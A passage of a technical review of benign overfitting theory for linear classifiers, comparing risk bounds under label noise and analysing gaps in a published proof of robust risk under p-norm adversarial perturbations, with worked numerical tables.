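Without flips, 1 − s equals 1/(1+ρ), and the condition becomes T > n‖μ‖₂√(2 log n). Wang and Thrampoulidis prove a condition of this form. For Gaussian noise of variance one, they require d to be at least of order n log n and at least a constant times n‖μ‖₂√(log 2n). The condition appears tight in their simulations. With d = 1,500 and n up to 150, they plotted the proportion of support vectors for five signal strengths, and the curves nearly coincided once they rescaled the horizontal axis to match the condition.

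Flipped labels make the condition easier to meet when the signal is strong. They keep s below 1 − 2η, so the left-hand side never falls below 2η, and a signal strength well above √(log n)/η is enough. However, Wang and Thrampoulidis's theorem for noisy labels also assumes that d is at least of order n‖μ‖₂². Hashimoto and colleagues show that only the proof needed this assumption. Their own theorem for noisy labels has no upper limit on the signal strength, though its constants grow as η tends to zero, as the lower bound of 2η suggests.

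When no labels are flipped and the signal is very strong, some examples are not support vectors, but this does no harm. When ‖μ‖₂ exceeds a constant times the largest noise length, Hashimoto and colleagues bound the error with a separate geometric argument that does not use the explicit formula.

### What the theorems prove

Chatterji and Long gave the first risk bound for this setting that holds at finite n and d. They analyze gradient descent directly, without inverting a matrix. To show that the flipped examples don't dominate the gradient, they prove by induction that at every step the largest loss of any training example is at most a constant times the smallest. An example whose loss is much larger than another's also has a larger gradient along its own noise vector, so its loss falls faster. This effect is proportional to d, while the combined interference from the other examples is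 at most of order n(‖μ‖₂² + √(d log n)). Their assumptions on d come from requiring the effect to outweigh the interference.

Because the losses are balanced, the clean examples outweigh a small share of flipped ones, and w's component along μ grows at every step. Which examples are flipped hardly matters, and the theorem holds even if an adversary chooses them. The idealised formulas likewise depend only on the number of flips. The resulting standard risk is at most η + exp(−c‖μ‖₂⁴/d).

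The idealised calculation gives a larger exponent. For weak signals, a² is about (1−2η)²n‖μ‖₂⁴/d, which is greater by a factor of n. In the example above, ‖μ‖₂⁴/d is 0.25 and n‖μ‖₂⁴/d is 25, so the bound is informative only with the extra factor. Chatterji and Long lose this factor in one step of their proof, where they bound the length of a sum of n vectors by the sum of their lengths. For nearly orthogonal vectors of similar size, Pythagoras' theorem gives a length smaller by a factor of about √n. Their assumptions on d already justify using this smaller length, so the factor of n can be restored without any new condition.

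Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, use the minimum-norm interpolator to obtain the factor n for clean labels. For noise of variance one, their exponent is a constant times n‖μ‖₂⁴/(n‖μ‖₂² + d), and this fraction is exactly the idealised a² with η = 0. For Gaussian noise, they also prove lower bounds on the risk that match up to constants, both when n‖μ‖₂² is much larger than d and when it is much smaller. Wang and Thrampoulidis obtain the same exponent for Gaussian noise and also recover the factor n for flipped labels.

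The table compares the results for noise of variance one, leaving out constants. All the results also require the signal strength to be above some constant, and Chatterji and Long require ‖μ‖₂² of order log n.

| Theorem | Noise | Flips | Dimension at least | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Long | sub-Gaussian | η below a small constant | n² log n and n‖μ‖₂² | ‖μ‖₂⁴/d |
| Cao and colleagues | sub-Gaussian | none | n² and n‖μ‖₂√(log n) | n‖μ‖₂⁴/(n‖μ‖₂² + d) |
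| Wang and Thrampoulidis | Gaussian | none | n log n and n‖μ‖₂√(log n) | n‖μ‖₂⁴/(n‖μ‖₂² + d) |
| Wang and Thrampoulidis | Gaussian | η below a small constant | n log n, n‖μ‖₂√(log n) and n‖μ‖₂² | n‖μ‖₂⁴/d |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | sub-Gaussian | any fixed η between 0 and ½ | n² | 1/(n/d + d/(n‖μ‖₂⁴)) |

### The transition at ρ = 1

Until the work of Hashimoto and colleagues, the theorems for flipped labels covered only signals with ‖μ‖₂² below about d/n, that is, ρ below about 1. Beyond that point they found a different behaviour. Their central estimate, for near-orthogonal noise with flipped labels, is that 1/a² is of order

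[ ηn/T + 1/‖μ‖₂² + T/(n‖μ‖₂⁴) ] / (1−2η)².

The transition is at ‖μ‖₂² ≈ T/n, or ρ ≈ 1. Below it, the last term dominates, and the classifier behaves much as it would with clean labels. Far above it, with η fixed, the first term dominates. That term does not contain ‖μ‖₂, so a stronger signal no longer improves the alignment. With clean labels, the first term is absent, and 1/a² continues to fall like 1/‖μ‖₂².

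The idealised formula agrees term by term, up to constant factors. As ρ grows, s tends to 1 − 2η and γ tends to √(T/n)/(2√(η(1−η))), so that

a → (1−2η)/(2√(η(1−η))) · √(T/n).

For the table of alignments this limit is 26.7, and the last max-margin entry with flips, 24.8, is close to it. By the formula, the transition is gradual, and with few flips it happens in two stages. The n/T term exceeds the 1/‖μ‖₂² term only once ρ reaches about 1/(4η(1−η)), which is 2.8 for η = 0.1 and 25 for η = 0.01. Between ρ = 1 and that value, the alignment still grows with the signal almost as if all labels were clean.

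The ceiling exists because a strong signal makes flipped examples harder to fit. Their coefficients αᵢ are (1+s)/(1−s) times those of the clean examples, and this ratio tends to (1−η)/η. At η = 0.1, the limit gives each flipped example nine times the weight of a clean one, so the two groups have equal total weight. Their contributions along μ then nearly cancel, and most of w consists of training noise.

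Hashimoto and colleagues bound the standard risk from above and below in terms of the same three-term expression, so the ceiling is not an artefact of an upper bound. Their result holds for Gaussian noise, possibly rescaled at random from one example to the next. When η is fixed, all variances are of similar size and d grows faster than n² (for noise vectors of similar length), benign overfitting occurs if ‖μ‖₂ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4) and provably fails otherwise.

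For noise of variance one, then, a weak signal suffices when

n‖μ‖₂⁴ is much larger than d.

Signals that satisfy this with ρ below 1 have strength between (d/n)^(1/4) and (d/n)^(1/2). Above that range, flipped labels are harmless as long as d is much larger than n. The ceiling of order √(d/n) does no harm on unperturbed inputs, but it will matter once an adversary can shift the test points.

The condition for weak signals seems to be close to a limit that applies to any learning method. Chatterji and Long cite a theorem that Jin proved in 2009 for a signal spread equally over k of the d coordinates. With n and the size of each entry fixed, no method can learn even from clean labels if k is at most of order √d, or equivalently if ‖μ‖₂⁴ is at most of order d. In Chatterji and Long's simulations, which used binary inputs and 100 examples with a tenth of the labels flipped, the max-margin classifier's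 test error approached 10% when k grew like d^0.55 or d^0.65 but stayed constant when k grew like √d.

### Unequal variances and heavier tails

When the noise has a general covariance matrix Σ, T still determines how easily the classifier can memorise, but a different quantity determines how much the memorised noise disturbs new points. For a weak signal and clean labels, each αᵢ is about 1/T and the score of μ is about n‖μ‖₂²/T. The random part of a test score has variance of about n·tr(Σ²)/T². In the ratio the factors of T cancel, leaving

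a² ≈ n‖μ‖₂⁴/tr(Σ²),

where a now stands for the score of μ divided by the standard deviation of the noise in the score. The exponent in the general theorem of Cao and colleagues reduces to this for weak signals, provided that no single direction dominates the noise.

The sum of squared variances, tr(Σ²), can stay bounded while T grows without limit. Cao and colleagues give the example of variances that decay like k^(−β) over the coordinates k = 1, 2, …, d, with n fixed. For β below ½, the signal strength has to grow faster than d^(1/4 − β/2). At β = ½, it only has to grow faster than (log d)^(1/4), and for β between ½ and 1, the required strength does not depend on the dimension. If the variances decay too fast, the noise vectors are no longer nearly orthogonal, because they all lie mostly along the same few directions.

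An intercept creates a milder problem of the same kind. It acts as an extra coordinate that equals one in every example, which gives all the noise vectors a common component. In Kondo's analysis, T must be large enough to dilute this component. When labels are noisy and the noise vectors have similar lengths, T must be at least of order n²/η.

Sub-Gaussian tails are not essential either. Hashimoto and colleagues allow noise whose coordinates have only slightly more than two finite moments and whose overall scale varies from example to example. Their proof relies on near-orthogonality but not on equal lengths, and it replaces 1/T with an average of the inverse squared lengths. The guarantee is weaker, with an excess risk of order 1/a² instead of one exponentially small in a², and it requires a higher dimension. With four finite moments, a fixed scale and noise of variance one, their sufficient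 condition requires d of order n³, and the power of n grows without bound as the number of moments approaches two. Their simulations suggest that benign overfitting fails with fewer than two moments.

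## What has been proved about the robust risk, and how?

Chatterji and Long bounded the standard risk of gradient descent after it has fitted noisy labels. Chen and colleagues extended this proof to adversarial training and bounded both the standard and the robust risk. For p-norm attacks with p at most 2, Chen and colleagues' conclusions hold, and their argument proves more than they state. For p above 2, one step of the proof requires a smaller perturbation budget than they assume.

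### The two theorems

The data come from the sub-Gaussian model, and the expected squared length of the noise is at least κd for a constant κ between 0 and 1. Let δ be the allowed probability of failure, and let C, G and R be constants that don't depend on any quantity in the table. The theorems assume the following.

| Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sample size | n ≥ C log(1/δ) |
| Dimension | d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ) and d ≥ Cn‖μ‖₂² |
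| Noise rate | η < 1/C |
| Signal strength | ‖μ‖₂² ≥ C log(n/δ) and ‖μ‖₂² ≥ Cε‖μ‖_q |
| Perturbation budget | ε ≤ R and ε ≤ γ_p, the training margin |
| First step size | 1/(Gdn) |
| Later step sizes | constant, at most 1/(GdnM) |

Here M is the larger of 1 and

[2d + ε(q−1)d^((3q−2)/(2q−2))/m(ε)] · exp(−m(ε)²/(Gd) + ε/G),

where m(ε) is the smallest worst-case score of the robust max-margin classifier. To state the bounds, write

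B = (‖μ‖₂² − 4ε‖μ‖_q) / ((C₂ + ε)√d) − C₃‖μ‖₂ (log n)/(log t).

With probability at least 1 − δ, after a sufficiently large number of steps t,

standard risk ≤ η + exp(−C₁B²),

robust risk ≤ η + exp(−C₁(B − ε)²) for 1 ≤ p ≤ 2,

robust risk ≤ η + exp(−C₁(B − εd^(1/2−1/p))²) for 2 < p < ∞.

B represents the alignment of the weights with the signal, and the terms subtracted from it bound the adversary's effect. When ε = 0 and t goes to infinity, the first bound reduces to the one Chatterji and Long proved.

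To interpret the bounds, Chen and colleagues fix n, let t go to infinity, and let the signal strength grow with the dimension as d^r. The main term of B is then of order d^(2r−1/2), which grows only if r is above 1/4. The condition d ≥ Cn‖μ‖₂² rules out r above 1/2. For r between 1/4 and 1/2 and p at most 2, both risks approach η as d grows. For larger p, they also require ε to be at most of order ‖μ‖₂/d^(1/q). This is stricter than necessary, since the last bound tends to η whenever ε is much smaller than ‖μ‖₂²/d^(1/q).

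### A budget capped by a constant

In this limit the signal strength goes to infinity while the budget stays below R. The theorems describe R as a "large enough" constant, but the proof works only if R is small. In the supplement, Chen and colleagues require ε to be at most 1/(2c₀^1.5), where c₀ is a constant greater than one, so the budget must be below one half. With d = 1,000,000 and r = 0.3, the signal strength is 63, so a classifier pointing along μ would tolerate any 2-norm budget up to 63. The theorems cover less than one per cent of that range.

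Chen and colleagues justify the cap by noting that adversarial training is meant for perturbations too small for people to notice. That is reasonable for images, but in this model a fixed budget becomes negligible next to the signal, so a theorem limited to such budgets can't show how much perturbation the trained classifier withstands. For p at most 2, the cap is unnecessary.

### How the proof works

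Write vᵢ = yᵢxᵢ for the signed inputs and ℓᵢ for the loss of example i after the attack, so that the total loss L is the sum of the ℓᵢ. The proof begins with four facts that Chatterji and Long established, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Every vᵢ has squared length between d/c₀ and c₀d.
- The inner product of two different vᵢ is at most c₀(‖μ‖₂² + √(d log(n/δ))) in absolute value.
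- The inner product μ·vᵢ lies between ½‖μ‖₂² and 1½‖μ‖₂² if the label of example i is correct, and between −1½‖μ‖₂² and −½‖μ‖₂² if it is flipped.
- The share of flipped labels exceeds η by at most a small constant.

Under the conditions on d, each inner product in the second fact is at most a small multiple of d/n, so the sum of all n − 1 of them is small compared with d.

**The losses stay balanced.** The proof is Chatterji and Long's induction with the attack added. If two examples have losses ℓ₁ > ℓ₂, then in a step of size h, example 1's own vector raises its score by at least hℓ₁d/c₀, and example 2's own vector raises its score by at most hℓ₂c₀d. The ratio ℓ₁/ℓ₂ therefore falls whenever it is well above c₀², and since the steps are short, the largest loss never exceeds 5c₀² times the smallest. The attack multiplies every loss by the same factor, exp(ε‖w‖_q), which cancels in the ratio.

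The supplement has a small error in its bound on the interference from the other examples. It replaces L by nℓ₂ on the grounds that ℓ₂ is the largest loss, but in this case ℓ₂ is the smaller of the two. The induction hypothesis gives L ≤ 5c₀²nℓ₂ instead, so a larger constant C fixes the step.

**The weights grow along the signal.** In one step, μ·w changes by h times

Σ ℓᵢ(μ·vᵢ) − εL(μ·g),

where g is the gradient of the dual norm ‖w‖_q. Each correctly labelled example contributes at least ½‖μ‖₂²ℓᵢ, and each flipped one at least −1½‖μ‖₂²ℓᵢ. The sum is therefore at least ½‖μ‖₂²L minus 2‖μ‖₂² times the flipped examples' share of the loss. Because the losses are balanced, that share is at most 5c₀² times the fraction of flipped labels. The proof requires it to be at most L/8, which leaves ¼‖μ‖₂²L. By Hölder's inequality the penalty takes away at most ε‖μ‖_q L. Now let S be the sum, over all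 steps so far, of the step size times the loss at that step. Then

μ·w ≥ (¼‖μ‖₂² − ε‖μ‖_q) S.

Since c₀ exceeds one, the requirement on the share holds only if fewer than one label in 40 is flipped. The theorems state this as η < 1/C without giving a value for C.

**The weights do not grow too fast.** By the triangle inequality, a step lengthens w by at most hL times the greatest length of vᵢ − εg. Chen and colleagues bound this length by (√c₀ + ε)√d, so

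‖w‖₂ ≤ (√c₀ + ε)√d · S.

The score of a test point concentrates, which gives a sub-Gaussian bound on the robust risk of η + exp(−c(a − εr)²), where a is the alignment and r = ‖w‖_q/‖w‖₂. This bound holds only when a exceeds εr. The proof then substitutes the two growth inequalities into the bound.

The theorem on robust risk omits this last condition, and is correct only if the difference is required to be positive. Suppose p = 4, n and ε are fixed, and the signal has strength d^0.3, spread evenly over the coordinates. For large d all the stated conditions hold, but B is of order d^0.1 and the adversary's term εd^(1/4) is far larger. The difference is negative but its square is large, so the bound tends to η even though the true robust risk tends to one. Chen and colleagues' interpretation of the bound meets the missing condition, because their limit on ε for p above 2 guarantees it.

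### The term in log t

The last term of B arises because the supplement uses the two growth inequalities only in the limit t → ∞, where they bound the alignment of the robust max-margin classifier, and then uses the convergence rate of Li and colleagues to return to finite t.

This second step contains an error. The supplement uses (log n)/(log t) as the rate for the distance, but that rate applies to one minus the cosine of the angle. For unit vectors, the squared distance is twice that quantity, so the distance is at most of order √((log n)/(log t)).

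The detour is also unnecessary. Both growth inequalities hold after every step, and both contain the same sum S. Dividing one by the other gives

μ·w/‖w‖₂ ≥ (¼‖μ‖₂² − ε‖μ‖_q) / ((√c₀ + ε)√d)

after every step, including the first. The bounds therefore hold without the log t term, and the theorem on convergence in direction plays no part in them.

The difference is large in practice. The log t term falls below the main term of B only when log t exceeds about (log n)√d/‖μ‖₂, or 2(log n)d/‖μ‖₂² with the square root restored. The table shows how many steps each threshold requires for n = 100, with ε = 0 and the unnamed constants set to one.

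| Dimension d | Signal strength | Steps needed, as stated | Steps needed, with the square root | Steps needed after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 10 | 10^40 | 10^1600 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 10^20 | 10^400 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 10^100 | 10^10000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 10^40 | 10^1600 | 1 |

Since d ≥ Cn‖μ‖₂², the number of steps in the third column is at least of order n^√n for any data that meet the stated conditions. The steps must also be tiny. For d = 40,000, a signal strength of 10 and a 2-norm budget of 0.5, the assumption on step sizes limits later steps to less than 10^−14, and one such step raises a training score by less than a billionth.

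One step is enough because the first update produces a multiple of the averaging classifier, Σ yᵢxᵢ. In the first row, where a tenth of the labels are flipped, this classifier's idealised alignment is 3.7, slightly above the 3.4 that training eventually reaches.

### The missing factor of √n

Chen and colleagues inherit the triangle inequality that costs Chatterji and Long a factor of √n, and near-orthogonality recovers the factor here too. Expanding the square gives

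‖Σ ℓᵢvᵢ‖₂² ≤ c₀d Σ ℓᵢ² + c₀(‖μ‖₂² + √(d log(n/δ))) L².

Because the losses are balanced, Σ ℓᵢ² is at most 5c₀²L²/n, and under the conditions on d, the second term is at most a small multiple of (d/n)L². The length is therefore at most of order √(d/n)·L, whereas the triangle inequality gives the weaker bound √d·L.

The bound on the penalty is also too generous. Chen and colleagues use ‖g‖₂ ≤ √d for every p. But the p-norm of g is exactly one, so its 2-norm is at most one when p ≤ 2, and at most d^(1/2−1/p) when p > 2. With both improvements, for p at most 2 and a budget bounded by a constant, the alignment after every step satisfies

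μ·w/‖w‖₂ ≥ c√n‖μ‖₂²/√d

for a constant c > 0. This uses only the assumptions already in the theorems.

The table compares the two versions with the idealised alignment of the max-margin classifier, for n = 100 and one flipped label in a hundred. Constants are again set to one, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

| Dimension d | Signal strength | ‖μ‖₂²/√d | √n‖μ‖₂²/√d | Idealised alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
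| 40,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 13.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 25 | 21.8 |

The corrected expression has the right size in every row. The original one would make the classifier look hardly better than chance in the first and third rows. The robust risk depends on the alignment minus the amount the adversary can remove, so leaving out the factor also understates the budget that the classifier tolerates, about tenfold here.

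Without an adversary, the order of magnitude of the corrected bound cannot be improved further. The bound already reaches (d/n)^(1/4), and Hashimoto and colleagues prove that benign overfitting fails below this threshold for Gaussian noise.

### Under 2-norm attacks the budget drops out

For p = 2, the gradient g is w/‖w‖₂, and the update becomes

w ← (1 − hεL/‖w‖₂) w + h Σ ℓᵢvᵢ.

The penalty only shrinks the existing weights. As long as the steps are small enough to keep the factor in brackets positive, the weights after any number of steps are a non-negative combination of vectors of the form Σ ℓᵢvᵢ. Each of these vectors has an inner product with μ of at least ¼‖μ‖₂²L and a length of at most order √(d/n)·L. The weights therefore have an alignment of at least order √n‖μ‖₂²/√d, a bound that does not involve ε.

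Nor does the penalty upset the balance of the losses. Shrinking w moves all the training scores towards zero in proportion, which brings them closer together. So neither part of the proof needs a budget bounded by a constant. It goes through for 2-norm budgets up to a constant multiple of √(d/n), the order of the training margin, and gives

robust risk ≤ η + exp(−c₁(c₂√n‖μ‖₂²/√d − ε)²)

whenever the difference in the exponent is positive. This agrees with the fact that, under 2-norm attacks, the budget used in training does not affect the limiting classifier.

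For other p below 2, the penalty can disturb the balance, but only slightly. Hölder's inequality gives |g·vᵢ| ≤ ‖vᵢ‖_q ≤ ‖vᵢ‖₂ ≤ √(c₀d). The combined effect on a training score is small compared with that of the example's own vector as long as ε is at most a small multiple of √d/n. Since d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ), any fixed ε satisfies this once C is large enough.

Wang and colleagues' theorem for two-layer neural networks under 2-norm attacks also requires d to be at least of order n²ε². They say that a more careful argument would remove the dependence on ε.

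### Above p = 2 the proof needs a smaller budget

The supplement does not use this estimate. For every p, it bounds |g·vᵢ| by √c₀·d, which is much larger than the √(c₀d) available for p at most 2. The proof that the losses stay balanced then has to compare d with

2n‖μ‖₂² + 2n√(d log(n/δ)) + 2nεd/√c₀.

Chen and colleagues write the last term as 2nε√c₀, omitting the factor d. With that factor restored, the step is valid only if ε is below about 1/n, but the theorems allow any ε up to a constant.

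For p at most 2, the sharper estimate repairs the step. For p above 2, it does so only in part, because the q-norm of a vector of d Gaussian coordinates really is of order d^(1/q). The total disturbance to one score is then of order nεd^(1/q), in proportion to the same step and average loss that give the example's own contribution of order d. It stays small if

ε ≤ c·d^(1/p)/n

for a small constant c. The training margin in the p-norm is of order d^(1/p)/√n, larger by a factor of √n, so the theorems' other conditions do not imply this one. For instance, with n = 1,000, d = 10,000,000 and p = 4, and constants again set to one, the proof covers budgets up to about 0.06. The stated conditions can allow up to about 0.5, and the training margin is about 2.

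The gap affects the two theorems differently. The bound on robust risk is informative only if εd^(1/2−1/p) is smaller than a multiple of ‖μ‖₂²/√d. Since ‖μ‖₂² is at most d/(Cn), every such budget already satisfies ε ≤ c·d^(1/p)/n. The robust bound as stated therefore still holds wherever the difference in its exponent is positive. The bound on standard risk does not limit ε in this way. For p above 2 it needs the extra condition, and so does the robust bound once it includes the missing factor of √n, because it then covers larger budgets.

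This is a gap in the proof, and the bound on standard risk may still hold without the extra condition. The estimate |g·vᵢ| ≤ ‖vᵢ‖_q allows for the worst case, in which the vector g matches the signs and sizes of one training input almost perfectly. After the first step, w is a balanced mixture of all n inputs, and g matches each of them only weakly and about equally, so most of its effect cancels when two examples are compared. A proof that tracked this cancellation might allow larger budgets.

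The theorems exclude the maximum norm, for which M would be infinite. They nominally include p = 1, but q is then infinite, so M is also infinite and the permitted step size is zero.

### Does the classifier robustly fit the training data?

Chen and colleagues claim benign overfitting but never show that the robust training error is small, so Wang and colleagues doubt the claim. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, however, describes it as demonstrated when the noise level is low.

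The proof shows that the total training loss L never exceeds 2n, but this bound does not establish that the classifier fits the training data, since the loss is already n at w = 0. The first lemma also states that the unperturbed training data are linearly separable, so an interpolating classifier exists, but the lemma does not show that training finds a robust one.

A theorem by Li and colleagues fills the gap. It shows that, for ε below the training margin, the average robust training loss after t steps is at most of order (log t)²/t, with a factor that depends on the step size and m(ε). Once the total loss L falls below one, every worst-case training score is positive. Chen and colleagues cite this theorem in their supplement, but use it only to show that the loss decreases at every step.

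Convergence in direction also implies robust interpolation after finitely many steps, because the limit's smallest worst-case score, m(ε), is positive. But this argument gives a very poor estimate of the number of steps. Under 2-norm attacks, the direction has to come within about 1/√n of its limit, and the proven rate guarantees this only after about n^(2n) steps, which is 10^400 for n = 100.

Both replies require ε to be strictly below the margin, whereas the theorems also allow ε to equal it. This makes no difference for p at most 2, because under the theorems' conditions the margin is at least of order √(n log n), well above any constant.

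Their own lemmas give a stronger answer, which needs no limit. Under 2-norm attacks, w is always a sum of vectors V = Σ ℓᵢvᵢ with non-negative coefficients. The inner product of V with a training example's signed input vₖ is at least

ℓₖd/c₀ − c₀(‖μ‖₂² + √(d log(n/δ))) L.

Because the losses are balanced, ℓₖ is at least L/(5c₀²n). The first term is therefore at least of order (d/n)L, and it outweighs the second for large C. Since the length of V is at most of order √(d/n)·L, every training example has a margin of at least order √(d/n) after every step. So the classifier robustly interpolates the training set from the first step on, for every 2-norm budget up to a constant multiple of √(d/n). The same calculation, with the penalty included, covers fixed budgets for other p below 2 and budgets up to c·d^(1/p)/n for p above 2.

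In the example with n = 100, d = 40,000, a signal strength of 10 and a tenth of the labels flipped, and under exact orthogonality, the first step gives the correctly labelled training examples a margin of 22.3 and the flipped ones a margin of 14.9. The largest margin that any linear classifier can achieve on all the training examples at once is 21.4. After one step, no 2-norm attack with a budget below 14.9 can change the classifier's prediction on any training example, but a budget of 3.7 is enough to change its prediction on half of the correctly labelled test inputs.

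## How strong must the signal be for a given perturbation and dimension?

Under 2-norm attacks, adversarial training converges to the ordinary max-margin classifier, and the adversary lowers every normalised score by exactly ε. The tolerated budget, at which the adversary can flip half of the correctly labelled test points, is therefore equal to the classifier's alignment a. When the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal to each other and to μ, the alignment is sγ, where γ is the training margin and s is the score of μ when every training example scores 1. This gives

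ε* = sγ.

Every training example lies at distance γ from the boundary, on the side of its recorded label, but a correctly labelled test point lies only sγ from the boundary on average.

### The tolerated budget as a share of the signal strength

Write λ = 4η(1−η). Substituting the formulas for s and γ gives

ε*/‖μ‖₂ = (1−2η) √( ρ / ((1+ρ)(1+λρ)) ),

where ρ = n‖μ‖₂²/T is the pooled signal-to-noise ratio. For small ρ the right-hand side is about (1−2η)√ρ. With ρ = 0.01 and a tenth of the labels flipped, for example, the classifier tolerates a budget of only 8% of the signal strength, however low its standard risk.

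As ρ grows, the share rises to a peak and then falls, because a strong signal makes the flipped examples harder to fit. It peaks at ρ = 1/√λ, where it equals (1−2η)/(1+√λ). The peak is 82% of the signal strength when one label in a hundred is flipped, 63% at one in twenty, 50% at one in ten and 33% at one in five. When a tenth of the labels are flipped, a max-margin classifier that fits them all never tolerates more than half the perturbation that the direction μ tolerates, whatever the sample size, the dimension and the signal strength. With clean labels there is no peak, and the share approaches one as ρ grows.

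For noise of variance one, the robust risk changes from nearly optimal to nearly one over a short range of budgets. At ε* it is about ½ + η/2. Three units below ε* it exceeds η by about 0.001, and three units above ε* it is more than 0.99. The width of this range does not depend on the signal strength, so for strong signals ε* is close to a sharp threshold.

### Three limits on the budget

Two other budgets matter besides ε*. One is equal to the signal strength, and beyond it no classifier does better than a constant guess. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proves that for smaller budgets, the linear classifier with direction μ minimises both the standard and the robust risk among all classifiers, provided the noise is Gaussian with variance one, the labels are clean and the classes are equally likely. The proof uses the Gaussian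 isoperimetric inequality, which states that among all regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction. A linear boundary therefore exposes the fewest points to an adversary.

Dobriban and colleagues find that accuracy and robustness conflict when one class is more common, because the best boundary position then depends on the perturbation budget. They do not conflict in this theory's balanced model, so the difference between ε* and ‖μ‖₂ comes entirely from having to learn the direction from n examples and fit every label.

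The limit ‖μ‖₂ on the adversary's 2-norm budget does not depend on the noise covariance. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) assumes a budget below ‖μ‖₂ for an arbitrary covariance Σ, since a larger budget would let the adversary cancel the signal completely. The best classifier has direction (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ rises from zero to infinity as the budget rises from zero to ‖μ‖₂. Without an adversary, this classifier favours coordinates with little noise. As the budget approaches ‖μ‖₂, the best direction approaches that of μ.

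The other budget is the training margin γ. A linear classifier can robustly interpolate the training set when the perturbation is smaller than γ. Since s is less than one, ε* is always smaller than γ. It is also always smaller than ‖μ‖₂. Under exact orthogonality, the signal strength equals γ precisely when ρ = 1/√λ, where the tolerated share is largest. For weaker signals, γ exceeds the signal strength, so training can succeed against an adversary that no classifier could withstand on test data.

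The next table gives all three limits for n = 100, d = 100,000, η = 0.1 and noise of variance one.

| Signal strength | ρ | s | Tolerated budget ε* | ε* as a share of signal strength | Training margin γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 2.4 | 24% | 32.6 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 8.0 | 40% | 35.0 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 20.0 | 50% | 40.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.73 | 35.6 | 36% | 48.9 |

A stronger signal narrows the gap between ε* and γ but does not close it. With flipped labels, the gap (1−s)γ always exceeds √(η/(1−η))·√(T/n), which is 10.5 in this example. So at every signal strength, the classifier has perfect robust accuracy on the training set but a robust risk close to one for some perturbation budgets.

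The exact risk formula illustrates this for the two weaker signals. The "best possible" columns give a lower bound on robust risk that holds for every classifier.

| Budget ε | Signal strength 10: max-margin | Signal strength 10: best possible | Signal strength 20: max-margin | Signal strength 20: best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
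| 2 | 0.420 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.118 | 0.551 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.980 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Robust training accuracy is 100% in every row, because even a budget of 30 is below both training margins. Monitoring it alone would therefore not reveal poor robustness on test data. At signal strength 10 and a budget of 5, the adversary can make nearly all test predictions disagree with their labels, although a classifier pointing along μ would have a robust risk of 0.100.

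Doubling the signal strength from 10 to 20 more than triples the tolerated perturbation budget ε*, from 2.4 to 8.0. For weak signals, ε* grows like the square of the signal strength, because a stronger signal moves the test points further from the boundary and makes the direction easier to learn.

### What a given budget requires

To bring the robust risk within about one percentage point of η at η = 0.1, the alignment has to exceed the budget by 2.3. Let b = ε + 2.3 be the alignment required. Setting ε* = b and collecting the terms in ρ gives

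(1 + 1/ρ)(λ + 1/ρ) = (1−2η)²T/(nb²),

a quadratic equation in 1/ρ. With n and T fixed, its positive root is

1/ρ = ½ [ √((1−2η)⁴ + 4(1−2η)²T/(nb²)) − 1 − λ ],

and the signal strength needed is √(ρT/n). When b is much smaller than √(T/n), this simplifies to

‖μ‖₂ ≈ (T/n)^(1/4) · √(b/(1−2η)).

The required signal strength doubles if b quadruples or the dimension grows by a factor of sixteen. Without an adversary, b is a constant, and the formula reduces to the familiar threshold of order (d/n)^(1/4).

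The table below compares the solution of the full equation for n = 100, d = 100,000 and η = 0.1 with the signal strength that a classifier pointing along μ would need.

| Budget ε | Needed along μ | Needed by the max-margin classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 22.3 | 44.8 |
| 30 | 32.3 | 77.6 |
| 40 | 42.3 | no signal is strong enough |

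When the perturbation budget is small, most of the required signal is needed just to learn the direction, and resisting the adversary adds little. Between budgets of 5 and 20, the required signal rises by about 1.7 units per unit of budget. Above 20 it rises steeply, because with flipped labels the alignment cannot exceed (1−2η)/√λ · √(T/n), which is 42.2 here.

Solving for the sample size instead, in the weak-signal range, gives

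n ≈ b²T / ((1−2η)²‖μ‖₂⁴).

The number of examples needed grows with the square of b. A budget of 5 requires about ten times as many examples as no adversary, since (7.3/2.3)² is about 10. Wang and colleagues' condition for two-layer networks, that ε/‖μ‖₂ be at most a small multiple of √ρ, scales the same way.

The full equation also puts an upper limit on n. With d = 100,000, a signal strength of 20 and a tenth of the labels flipped, bringing the robust risk within a percentage point of η takes about 20 examples for a budget of 2, 75 for a budget of 5 and 188 for a budget of 7. No sample size is enough for a budget of 8. The tolerated budget ε* peaks at 10 with about 420 examples, then falls because the classifier has to fit each additional flipped label. At 920 examples, ε* is 9.3, while the averaging classifier, which by then no longer fits the flipped examples, would tolerate 16.8.

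More data helps learners that don't have to fit every label. Kumano studies linear transformers, simplified attention networks that infer a classifier from N labelled examples in their input. With clean labels, a fixed dimension and enough layers, one such network has a robust error within order 1/N of the best possible for every perturbation budget below the signal strength. Its input contains only unperturbed examples of the new task, though it was trained adversarially on other tasks. Kumano also shows that, under mild conditions, robust prediction needs more examples than standard prediction to reach the same excess risk.

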